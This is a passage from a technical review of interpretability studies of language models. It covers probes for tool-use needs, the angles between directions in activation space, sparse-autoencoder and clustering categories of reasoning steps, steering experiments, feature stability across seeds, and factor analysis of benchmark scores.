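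Classifiers that used only the text of the requests, not the four models' activations, reached 83% to 86%, so wording alone is enough to predict most of the answers. In particular, under the labelling rules, a request's explicit verbs determine whether it counts as changing the world. "Find a hotel" counts as asking for information even if the user probably wants to book one.

To separate meaning from wording, Choo and colleagues wrote 220 misleading requests. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the answer is already in the request. On this set, the probes got all three answers right for only 58.18% to 62.27% of requests. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show where they failed:

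| Requirement | Layer of the probe | Accuracy on the 920 requests | Accuracy on misleading requests aimed at this requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| External information | 14 | 97.28% | 72.73% |
| Transformation | 7 | 97.28% | 67.14% |
| Changing the world | 16 | 99.24% | 97.26% |
| All three correct | – | 94.02% | 60.45% (all 220) |

The text classifiers fell further, to between 36% and 39%. The probes therefore detect something beyond the surface cues these classifiers use, but misleading wording still strongly affects the probes.

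Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information. As they note, that would require changing the activations and checking whether the models then choose or use tools differently. Because the probes learned from human labels, the study also cannot show that the models themselves divide requests this way.

### Near-right angles in high dimensions

For Llama, Choo and colleagues also measured the cosines between the three probes' weight vectors:

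- external information and transformation: 0.016
- external information and changing the world: −0.009
- transformation and changing the world: −0.030

All three are close to 0, but Choo and colleagues caution that these values do not establish the requirements as independent in the model.

Random vectors would give similar values. If we rotate two random vectors of length 1 in *D* dimensions together so that one lies along the first axis, their cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's *D* coordinates add up to 1, and it is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/*D*. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√*D* in size. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which gives 1/64, or 0.016.

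The three measured cosines are 1.0, 0.6 and 1.9 times the typical size for random pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions. Among three random pairs, at least one would have a cosine as large as the largest measured, 0.030, about 16% of the time. About 99.7% of random pairs form an angle between 87.3 and 92.7 degrees. Unrelated directions are therefore expected to be nearly orthogonal, so the measured angles are not evidence of a special arrangement.

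Probes trained on shuffled labels at the same layers would be a better baseline than random vectors, because they also go through training. The overlap between probes also depends on the training set. Every combination of answers is equally common in this one, so a probe for one requirement gains nothing by also detecting another. If most requests for external information had also needed a calculation, the probes for those two requirements might have overlapped more, even in the same model.

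The three probes also come from different layers (14, 7 and 16). All layers have 4,096 coordinates, but a direction may not have the same meaning in each. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that comparing directions from different layers requires an explicit map between them. Without one, even two probes for the same requirement could have a cosine near 0. Choo and colleagues could check this by comparing the transformation probes from layers 7 and 16 and measuring the angles between all three requirements at a single layer.

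Yao and colleagues also distinguish between a probe and the direction along which an activation moves when a property changes. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its activation when a request needs external information and (1, 1) when it needs a transformation. These directions are 45 degrees apart. A probe for the first property must not respond to the second, so its weights must be perpendicular to (1, 1), for example (1, −1). Likewise, the weights of a probe for the second must be perpendicular to (1, 0), for example (0, 1). The angle between these probes is 135 degrees. The angle between probes can therefore mislead a researcher about the angle between the directions they would use for steering.

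The right angles between AutoSkill's components are not evidence about the model either, because PCA imposes them on any data, even random noise.

### Angles depend on the inner product

The angle between two vectors also depends on the inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number used to calculate lengths and angles. The usual rule multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), this gives 1 − 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular. Recording the first coordinate in units half as large changes the vectors to (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their inner product is now 4 − 1 = 3 and each has length √5, so the cosine of the angle is 3/5 = 0.6 and the angle is about 53 degrees.

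Such a change need not affect a network's behavior. Doubling one coordinate of a layer's activations and halving the next layer's weights on that coordinate leaves the output the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that, in a simple network, multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves all later activations unchanged. A steering vector v becomes Av and has exactly the same effect, but the angles between steering vectors generally change.

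Park and colleagues make the same point about the last step of a language model. Next-word probabilities depend only on the inner products of a context vector λ with each word's vector γ. If every γ becomes Aγ and every λ becomes A⁻ᵀλ, the inner products stay the same, and so do the probabilities. The angles between word vectors can change, but the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for either set of angles.

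How far this applies to a real transformer depends on where the vectors come from. In ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, each token gets a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Yao and colleagues show that the model's weights can change in ways that alter the angles among keys and among queries but not the output. These changes don't affect the main activations passed from layer to layer, which AutoSkill and TACIT use, so they don't undermine measurements of angles there. Yao and colleagues also accept that angles can be facts about one trained model, but they want evidence that the angles recur in other training runs before generalizing.

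Even within one trained model, whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how the researcher scales the coordinates. Choo and colleagues standardised every coordinate before training their probes, but Kang and colleagues did not. On a standardised scale, AutoSkill's components would in general no longer be perpendicular.

### An inner product based on concepts

Park and colleagues propose using a causal inner product, defined as one that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, for example, because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Changing from English to French and changing from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot do both.

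Finding it directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues therefore assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is uncorrelated with its value for any separable concept. This leads to the formula

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In effect, it measures each direction relative to how much the word vectors vary along it.

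In the small example, suppose the word vectors' two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Doubling the first coordinate raises its variance to 4. The new inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) is (2 × 2)/4 − (1 × 1)/1 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular again. Rescaling the coordinates also changes the covariance matrix, which cancels the effect of the rescaling on the inner product.

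Park and colleagues tested the formula on the word vectors of LLaMA-2, using their 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related concepts, such as different verb forms, overlapped. Capitalisation overlapped with most of the language pairs, possibly because German capitalises all nouns and English does not.

This is a reasonable solution to the problem of arbitrary scale, but requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular does not determine a single inner product. In *d* dimensions, *d* numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them. The formula, like the rest of their theory, also does not cover the intermediate layers.

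A more basic objection is that the right angles may not be informative. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observed occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. They make the same criticism of *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the framework to categories such as "animal". According to Yao and colleagues, the criticism is that near-right angles arise in high dimensions anyway, and that whitening, the rescaling built into the formula, can also produce them. If so, the overlaps between related concepts, which chance would not produce, are better evidence for the causal inner product than the many values near 0.

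A model may also represent more independent concepts than it has dimensions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space of *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions under any inner product. With more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, so even two fully independent skills could have directions that are not perpendicular.

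Applying the idea to skills would also require deciding which skills are separable. This is fairly easy to judge for words, because anyone can check that "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. For mathematics, someone would have to decide whether a solution can involve more algebra without changing how much proof it contains. AutoSkill is meant to find skills without such human judgements, but researchers would have to make them before they could measure angles with a causal inner product.

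## Reasoning skills found by sparse autoencoders and clustering

A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. A standard probability bound guarantees a set of about 28,000 directions in which every pair has a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, meaning the angle between them is within 6 degrees of a right angle. If the cosines can range from −0.2 to 0.2, the guaranteed number exceeds 10¹⁷.

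According to the superposition hypothesis, language models use this room to store additional features, but the features then interfere with one another. Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 with the directions of 20 other active features of the same strength. Reading the feature by projection then adds or subtracts a tenth of that strength for each of the others. If the signs are random, the typical error is √20 × 0.1 = 0.45 times the feature's own strength. With only two other active features, it is 0.14. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

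Superposition would prevent all features from being orthogonal to one another, but ten or twenty skills still could be, because they easily fit into 4,096 dimensions. The reason to drop orthogonality for such short lists is that skills with a shared step may overlap, as noted earlier.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, the dictionary:

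z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first equation gives each dictionary entry, or feature, a strength. The function σ sets most strengths to zero and leaves none negative. In the common TopK variant, σ keeps only the *k* largest. The second equation multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. Training adjusts both steps to bring ĥ as close to h as possible.

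SAE feature directions can lie at any angle to one another. In the earlier example with three languages at 120 degrees in a plane, PCA would return two perpendicular axes, at least one of which is not a language. An SAE with three features could describe each text by one language and its strength. Because strengths are never negative, opposite poles require separate features, which can both be active in the same solution, unlike the two poles of an AutoSkill component.

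A large dictionary has many more features than the activations have dimensions, and many of these features are narrow, such as one for percent signs after numbers. A dictionary of 15 features cannot reconstruct the activations in such detail, so training favours broad patterns that account for much of the variation.

### Sorting the sentences of reasoning models

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used very small dictionaries to find the types of step that reasoning models take. These models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Most of those in the study started as base models, which have learned only to predict text. The procedure was as follows:

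1. Collect the models' answers to 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects from law to physics. This gave 430,122 sentences.
2. Average the activations over each sentence.
3. Train SAEs with 5 to 50 features on these averages, with at most three features active per sentence.
4. Show OpenAI's o4-mini sentences from each resulting category and have it write a title and description.
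5. Have a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, score each set of categories.

The score averages three measures. Consistency is how accurately the second model identifies a category's sentences from its description. Completeness is how well sentences fit their assigned category. Independence is the share of category pairs whose descriptions the model rates as clearly different in function. Scores tended to rise with the number of categories but levelled off between 10 and 20. A revised version of the paper uses 5 to 15 categories for each of nine reasoning models.

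The table groups the categories of three Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which are reasoning models trained from base models with reinforcement learning. The model o4-mini wrote the titles but did not group the categories into rows.

| Role of the sentence | 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Arithmetic computation; algebraic manipulation; symbolic derivation | Arithmetic calculation; substitution and computation; recording expressions | Calculation steps; performing calculation steps |
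| Recalling or explaining | Known equations; background knowledge; definitions | Known formulas and laws; constants and formulas; functional explanation | Standard equations; background knowledge; conceptual elaboration |
| Planning | Specifying actions; articulating subtasks | Step-by-step planning; specifying subproblems | Stepwise analysis; outline headings |
| Concluding | Answer declarations | Answer declaration | Conclusion statements |
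| Applying rules, often legal | Legal findings and conclusions | Asserting propositions | Issue spotting |
| Restating the problem | – | – | Listing given data |

Venhoff and colleagues also considered measuring independence by the cosines between the features' directions. The cosines were consistently close to 1, meaning that the directions were almost parallel even though their descriptions differed, so the team compared the descriptions instead. A large component common to all sentence vectors could explain the high cosines, in which case the differences between categories would lie in the small remainder. In AutoSkill, by contrast, perpendicular directions had nearly identical labels.

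### A base model guided by a reasoning model

To test whether base models can already carry out these steps, Venhoff and colleagues trained a steering vector for each category. They gave the base model the text before a typical sentence from that category, and adjusted the vector to make the reasoning model's sentence more likely and the base model's own continuation less likely. They also trained a "bias" vector on randomly chosen reasoning traces, aiming to capture what all the traces share, such as the use of the first person.

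In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model processes it. At each token, the SAE identifies the most active category in the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. The original version tries several steering strengths and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability, so the reasoning model influences word choice as well as the timing of steps.

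The original results on MATH-500, in percent, were:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57.1 |
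| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91 |

The R1-Distill models learned by imitating the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, while QwQ-32B's training included reinforcement learning. In the revised version, which separates these two routes more clearly, the hybrid closes about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only about 11% for distilled ones. The claim that base models can already reason is therefore much better supported for reinforcement learning than for distillation.

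The revised version also gives the base model a bare question-and-answer prompt but instructs the reasoning models to reason step by step. This difference may account for some of the gap, and the steering may partly make up for the missing instruction.

Much of the 91% does not depend on the categories. With the bias vector alone, the QwQ hybrid scored 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap. Adding category vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right time added 7.6 points to the bias vector's score, about a third of the gap. This is good evidence that the categories carry useful information, but the bias vector, a single general shift towards the style of a reasoning model, contributes more.

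The hybrids also use the categories unevenly. With the distilled 14B model on MATH-500, "Problem Restatement" accounts for 82% of the steered positions and "Metacognitive Markers" for 17%.

Steering doesn't validate the SAE's directions either, because Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors separately in the base model. They used the SAE only to sort sentences and to choose a category at each moment. They expect that other clustering methods, or categories designed by hand, would probably work similarly. The hybrid's success is therefore no reason to prefer model-derived categories to human ones.

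### AlgoTrace and the travelling salesperson

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for smaller steps using AlgoTrace, a method that assigns individual tokens to groups. They compared Microsoft's Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained further in reasoning. The main task was the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The other tasks were a logic puzzle (3-SAT), competition mathematics (AIME) and finding paths through a network.

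The clustering study ran five or ten answers per task through Phi-4 and took the activations at layer 17. The *k*-means algorithm then sorted the tokens into 50 clusters by repeatedly assigning each token to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its tokens. Like an SAE, *k*-means does not require perpendicular directions, but unlike an SAE, it puts each token in exactly one cluster.

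Some clusters correspond to the computation the model is doing rather than the token it is about to write. For example, one cluster is active just before the model writes a distance if it must first work out the next pair of cities. The cluster is inactive if the model has just written that pair down, even though the next token is still a distance.

The clusters also showed that the two models used different strategies. Phi-4 usually tried every route or guessed one at random. Phi-4-Reasoning often began with the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited city, and then checked and modified the route.

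Lippl and colleagues turned a cluster into a steering vector by averaging the outputs of 35 attention heads over the cluster's tokens. Attention heads are components that pass information between tokens, and the team chose these 35 for their influence on six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capitals. The next table shows how six of these vectors affected Phi-4's travelling-salesperson answers. The first results column uses the best layer and strength for each vector, and the second uses the same layer and strength for all.

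| Vector | Behaviour measured | Change at best setting | Change at shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of nearest-neighbour routes | +56.1% | +0.7% |
| Generate new path | Number of different routes | +143.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before first distance calculation | −86.5% | −85.9% |
| Produce final answer | Tokens before final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% |
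| Compare or verify | Words about comparison | +1,103.7% | +30.5% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Words about verification | +706.5% | −26.1% |

The vectors for generating routes, computing distances and giving the final answer work at both settings. The evidence for verification is weaker because none of the six vectors increased verification words at the shared setting, and counting such words does not show that the model checked anything. The comparison result may also be partly due to vocabulary. When Lippl and colleagues built a vector from only the 100 words the original vector promotes most, it increased comparison words even more, by 2,458.5%.

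### Transfer and composition

If the vectors represent general skills, they should work in other tasks. In one test, Lippl and colleagues took vectors from a simple exercise in naming the first or last point of a path. They added them to Phi-4's activations just after it had written a route for a traveling salesperson problem. The "first" vector made the model more likely to mention the first city next, and the "last" vector made it more likely to mention the last city. These different, predictable effects are convincing evidence that a very simple operation transfers between tasks.

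The vectors transferred from competition mathematics have less specific effects. Those for solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning all made Phi-4 produce more routes and a larger share of nearest-neighbour routes. The vectors for these supposedly different skills may have the same effect because they all strengthen a general tendency to reason at length, like the bias vector in the hybrid model.

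Lippl and colleagues also tested whether adding two vectors combines two skills. The task gave the model two paths and the rewards of several points, and the model had to name the end point with the higher reward. This requires finding the end of each path and comparing rewards. Adding the vectors for these two operations let Llama-3-8B do the task as well without examples as it normally did with them.

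The same sum had a weaker effect in Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, the two models that most of AlgoTrace's other results come from. Lippl and colleagues suggest that different models may combine skills differently.

### Discovered groups and supplied names

Both studies grouped sentences or tokens without labels, but people and language models interpreted the groups. Venhoff and colleagues describe their method as free of manual or model-derived assumptions, which is true of the grouping but not of the names. They prompted o4-mini to give the "precise cognitive function" of each group, and they instructed the judge that scored consistency to ignore the topic of a sentence.

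A human annotator named 15 categories from the same kind of sentences without seeing o4-mini's titles. The human's names fully agreed with o4-mini's for eight categories, partly for six and not at all for one. Where they differed, the human tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini the function. For example, the human called one category "Calculate physical properties", while o4-mini called it "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues count the partial matches as support for their labels. But these matches also show that the same group can look like a subject or a procedure, which is the ambiguity that affects AutoSkill's labels.

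The descriptions also repeatedly exclude hypotheses, assumptions and expressions of uncertainty, even for categories whose sentences are plain arithmetic. These exclusions may have come from the five example categories that the prompt can optionally include.

AlgoTrace's labels have a similar problem, because the prompt asked GPT-4o for the "algorithmic role" of each cluster. A language model later classified eight of the 46 clusters from one set of answers as linguistic patterns such as punctuation. Several of the other 38 have nearly identical labels, so they probably represent fewer than 38 distinct steps.

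Steering helped to choose between two labels for one cluster. GPT-4o described the cluster as "Proposed alternative routes", but Lippl and colleagues called it "compare or verify" because comparisons often followed its tokens. Steering with the cluster's vector increased comparison words more than steering with any other vector did, which supports their label, subject to the reservation about vocabulary above.

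### Comparison with human accounts of reasoning

Gandhi and colleagues, cited by Venhoff and colleagues, list four behaviours that expert humans share with strong language models: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Only subgoal setting has clear counterparts among the 30 categories in the table above. Some other models have categories for remarks about the reasoning itself, such as QwQ's "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins", which may overlap with verification.

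A model may have a behaviour even if no category describes it. In one published example, a hybrid model's answer first estimated a maximum as 1, noted that this was too low, tried other values and reached the correct value of 17. None of the six categories that steered this answer is called verification. With only 10 or 15 features, an SAE can easily miss a step that is rare but important.

The table has no separate categories for the types of inference in Fang and colleagues' cognitive taxonomy, such as deduction and analogy. A category such as "Conclusion statements" can contain the result of any of these types, because it groups sentences by their role in the answer rather than by how the inference works.

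Some categories partly match a school subject or a task type. Legal sentences form their own group in the 0.5B and 7B models, and QwQ's "Speculating answer choices" category probably reflects the multiple-choice format of MMLU-Pro.

AlgoTrace's clusters resemble textbook methods more closely. They include the nearest-neighbour rule, trying every route, and breadth-first search, which explores a network level by level. But Lippl and colleagues note that clusters do not always match a known algorithm. They leave collecting human reasoning on the same tasks to future work, so the resemblance is to written methods, which the models have probably read about, rather than to observed human thinking.

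### Different seeds, different features

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the seed matters. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, then matched the features of each pair to make the overall similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

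Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was higher for SAEs with fewer features, for SAEs trained longer, and for an older type of SAE that penalises large feature strengths instead of keeping only the *k* largest.

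Features with clear labels did not always recur in the second SAE. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

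The sparsity setting can greatly affect whether features recur across SAEs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on another small Pythia model. With 64 features active per token, 64% of the features recurred in both other SAEs. With 128 active, 56% did, and with 256 active, only 3% did. In the last case most features hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

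Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic picture in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most features were either stable, recurring in nearly all runs, or unstable, recurring in almost none. Removing unstable features barely affected the SAEs' reconstruction of GPT-2's activations or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Unstable features responded more often to parts of words, while stable ones responded more often to phrases and broader meanings.

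The unstable features also span similar subspaces in every run, although their individual directions differ. Much of the instability may therefore come from using different axes for the same subspace. PCA has the same ambiguity when several components have equal variance, and NDM avoids it by identifying only the subspace.

### Few broad directions or many narrow ones

These results give some support to AutoSkill's use of a few broad directions. PCA has no random starting point, so the same solutions always give the same components up to sign. Small dictionaries are also more stable than large ones, and narrow features are the most likely to disappear in another run. A short list is also practical because AutoSkill tests each candidate with a pilot run, which would be impossible for 131,000 features.

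Venhoff and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for short lists. They trained a 15-feature SAE on the 7B Open-Reasoner-Zero model with five seeds, and an average of 93% of the features matched between runs, with cosines above 0.7. However, if the directions within each SAE are nearly parallel, as they report for their dictionaries in general, even unrelated features could pass that threshold. They do not report cosines for unmatched pairs, so it is hard to tell how meaningful the 93% is. Agreement between seeds also does not settle which layer or how many features to use. The published list for the same model uses another layer and has 10 categories instead of 15.

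The stable features in larger dictionaries are also too numerous to all be orthogonal to each other. In Lim and colleagues' most stable setting, about 5,200 features recurred in all three SAEs, but the activations had only 512 dimensions. Features with close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur than isolated ones, contrary to what Lim and colleagues had expected. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so most are unlikely to be chance matches between nearby directions.

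Many of these features are probably too narrow to call skills, so a short list of orthogonal directions could still summarise a model's skills well. But the summary depends on choices that the activations do not determine, such as how many directions to include and how to select them.

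## Benchmark questions: difficulty, task type and ability

Kang and colleagues judged by eye how well AutoSkill's components separate school subjects. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, measured how closely the main axes of a representation follow human categories of benchmark question. They wanted to estimate a model's score on a large benchmark from a few dozen questions, because running every new model on the whole benchmark is expensive. Their method, RepCore, groups questions that models represent in similar ways and picks one from each group.

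The analysis uses BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 6,511 questions in 27 subtasks. The subtasks include evaluating logical formulas, working out dates and spotting sarcasm.

### One space for many models

Activations from different models are not directly comparable, because they differ in length and in what each coordinate means. RepCore therefore trains a small network to bring them into a common space:

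1. Have ten models answer every question, and record whether each answer is correct.
2. Take the last layer's activation at the final token of each answer.
3. Multiply it by a matrix specific to that model, which gives 4,096 numbers whatever the model's size.
4. Pass these through a network that all ten models share, which narrows them to 512, then 128, then 32 numbers.
5. Use a linear classifier to predict from the 32 numbers whether the answer was correct, and adjust the matrices, network and classifier to improve the prediction.

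The classifier was trained on 70% of the questions. On unseen questions, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one up to about 90% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then applied PCA, without the classifier, to each model's 6,511 × 32 matrix. They repeated the procedure with ten different sets of ten models, which gave 100 analyses. On average, the first three components explained 50.12%, 16.21% and 9.21% of the variance.

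These components are perpendicular in the 32-dimensional space, but they are not directions in any model's activations. The shared network is non-linear, so a component does not correspond to a fixed vector that a researcher could add to steer a model. The components also describe the model's state at the end of its answer, not while it is working on the question.

### Difficulty on the first component

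Zhang and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by its pass rate, the share of the models they tested that answered it correctly. Scores on the first component had a rank correlation of about 0.46 with the pass rate. They call difficulty the dominant influence on this component.

Task type seems to matter more than difficulty in Zhang and colleagues' figures. The 27 subtasks account for about 53% of the variation in rank (an epsilon squared of about 0.53, apparently also for the first component), while difficulty accounts for 21% (the square of the 0.46 rank correlation). The comparison slightly favours the subtasks, because each can have its own average while the correlation only captures a steady rise or fall, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Chance does not explain the 0.53 either, because they used a version of epsilon squared that corrects for the number of categories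 and gives random labels a value near 0.

The training also makes a difficulty axis likely. The classifier predicts correctness from position along a single direction in the 32-dimensional space, so training pushes correct and incorrect answers apart along that direction. If most models get a question right, any particular model usually does too, so positions along this direction will correlate with the pass rate. PCA finds directions with large variance, so it will tend to pick up this one.

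The result is therefore partly supervised, unlike AutoSkill's components. It shows which properties of a question are prominent in a representation trained to predict success. Applying PCA to each model's activations before step 3 would show whether difficulty is a main axis without that training. GPT-5's descriptions of AutoSkill's axes often mix difficulty and length with other contrasts, which suggests that difficulty might be a main axis, but Kang and colleagues did not measure this.

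### Comparing questions of equal difficulty

Subtasks differ in difficulty, so a direction that tracks only difficulty can appear to distinguish task types. Suppose a benchmark has 100 date questions, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard, and 100 sarcasm questions, of which 20 are easy and 80 are hard. Every easy question has the same high score on a direction, and every hard question has the same low score. Epsilon squared for the two task types is 0.36, because most date questions score high and most sarcasm questions score low, but the two types have the same scores among questions of equal difficulty.

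Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by sorting the 6,511 questions by pass rate and dividing them into 20 bands of about 326. They calculated epsilon squared within each band and averaged the results, weighting each band by its number of questions. For the subtasks, the average was about 0.54, nearly the same as the 0.53 for the whole benchmark, so differences in overall difficulty between subtasks do not explain the association with task type.

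However, the bands do not rule out the effect of a model's own strengths. They control for models' average accuracy, but each set of 32 numbers comes from one model, and training arranges these sets by that model's success. A model that is strong on dates and weak on sarcasm may get most of the date questions right and most of the sarcasm questions wrong, even among questions that half of all models answer correctly. An axis for correctness would then separate the two subtasks within a band. Repeating the analysis separately for each model's correct and incorrect answers would remove much of this effect.

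Task type is also hard to separate from wording and answer format. Questions in a subtask usually share a template, and the expected answers may all be "True" or "False", or all be option letters. Because RepCore uses the activation at the end of the answer, it may group questions by the form of their answers rather than the reasoning they need. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as evidence of task-specific reasoning patterns, but they report no comparison with embeddings of the question text, which might separate the subtasks just as well.

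### Five broad abilities

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the subtasks into five abilities: logical, language, mathematical, spatial or temporal, and knowledge. Within the difficulty bands, epsilon squared for these abilities was about 0.20.

Epsilon squared was bound to drop from 0.54 when subtasks were grouped by ability, because each ability is a union of whole subtasks and cannot account for more of the variation than they do. Random groups of subtasks provide a more useful comparison. Some of the 27 subtasks are versions of one task with three, five or seven objects, and merging these leaves 23 tasks. Sorting the 23 tasks into five groups at random would preserve, on average, about 4/22 of the differences between them. That gives an epsilon squared of roughly 0.10, about half the value for the five abilities.

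This is modest evidence that the representation reflects something broader than individual subtasks. Random groupings of so few tasks vary considerably, and some would come close to 0.20. The paper's p-values, with medians below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, don't resolve this because their calculation assumes that each question is independent evidence. A better test would shuffle whole tasks among the five abilities and recalculate epsilon squared each time.

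The categories are also debatable. Zhang and colleagues chose them and put "Penguins in a table" under knowledge, although the question supplies the table. They classed Geometric shapes, which asks the model to identify a figure from drawing code, as mathematical rather than spatial. A different grouping might fit better, so the low value could result from these categories rather than from a lack of broad abilities in the models.

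### Whether the components help choose questions

If a component captures an important skill, choosing benchmark questions spread along it should help predict how models will rank. Zhang and colleagues tested this by selecting questions from the first three components, separately and in combination. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the models, with their results for randomly chosen questions for comparison.

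| Basis for choosing questions | 10 questions | 30 questions | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.668 | 0.852 | 0.905 |
| Component 1 | 0.665 | 0.857 | 0.907 |
| Component 2 | 0.662 | 0.853 | 0.907 |
| Component 3 | 0.689 | 0.859 | 0.900 |
| Components 1 and 2 | 0.689 | 0.871 | 0.917 |
| All 32 dimensions | 0.718 | 0.870 | 0.913 |

The first component did no better than random choice, although Zhang and colleagues call it a robust basis for prediction. Two components together did slightly better, and with 30 or more questions they matched the full space. These results support summarizing the questions in a few dimensions, but they give little reason to treat any single axis as a skill.

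### Factors in benchmark scores

Another way to look for skills is to ignore activations and compare the scores of many models on many tasks. Psychologists use factor analysis for this kind of problem when they study human abilities. For a model with task scores x, standardised across models, it assumes

x = Lf + e,

where f contains the model's level on each of a few hidden factors, L contains the loadings, which state how strongly each task depends on each factor, and e is variation specific to a single task. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the correlations between tasks are R = LLᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the task-specific variances. PCA has no such term, so its components can also absorb peculiarities of one task.

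Factors describe differences between models, not directions inside a single model. If every model were equally good at proofs, their proof scores would not vary and no factor would represent proof, even if each model had a clear internal direction for it. Larger models also tend to do better on most tasks, which can produce a factor that does not correspond to any particular mechanism inside them.

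*From Benchmarks to Skills* applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 tasks and found eight factors. Its authors, with help from language models, named them general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found only one factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, the benchmark used for RepCore, and kept five factors. One of them accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks share.

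### How the factors compare with human categories

The eight factors follow answer format quite closely. Classification tasks dominate three of them, and tasks that require written answers dominate another three. *From Benchmarks to Skills* nevertheless concludes that the factors reflect shared demands on behaviour rather than format or domain. Scoring also depended on format, since classification tasks used standard metrics while DeepSeek-R1 judged the written answers. Some of the separation between factors could therefore come from the judge's preferences.

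Subject matter had less influence. A test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing loaded on the same factor as a test about legal contracts. *From Benchmarks to Skills* attributes this to both tests being relatively easy. Harder legal questions and medical questions both loaded on the factor for specialist knowledge. Difficulty can therefore look like a skill in benchmark scores as well as in activations.

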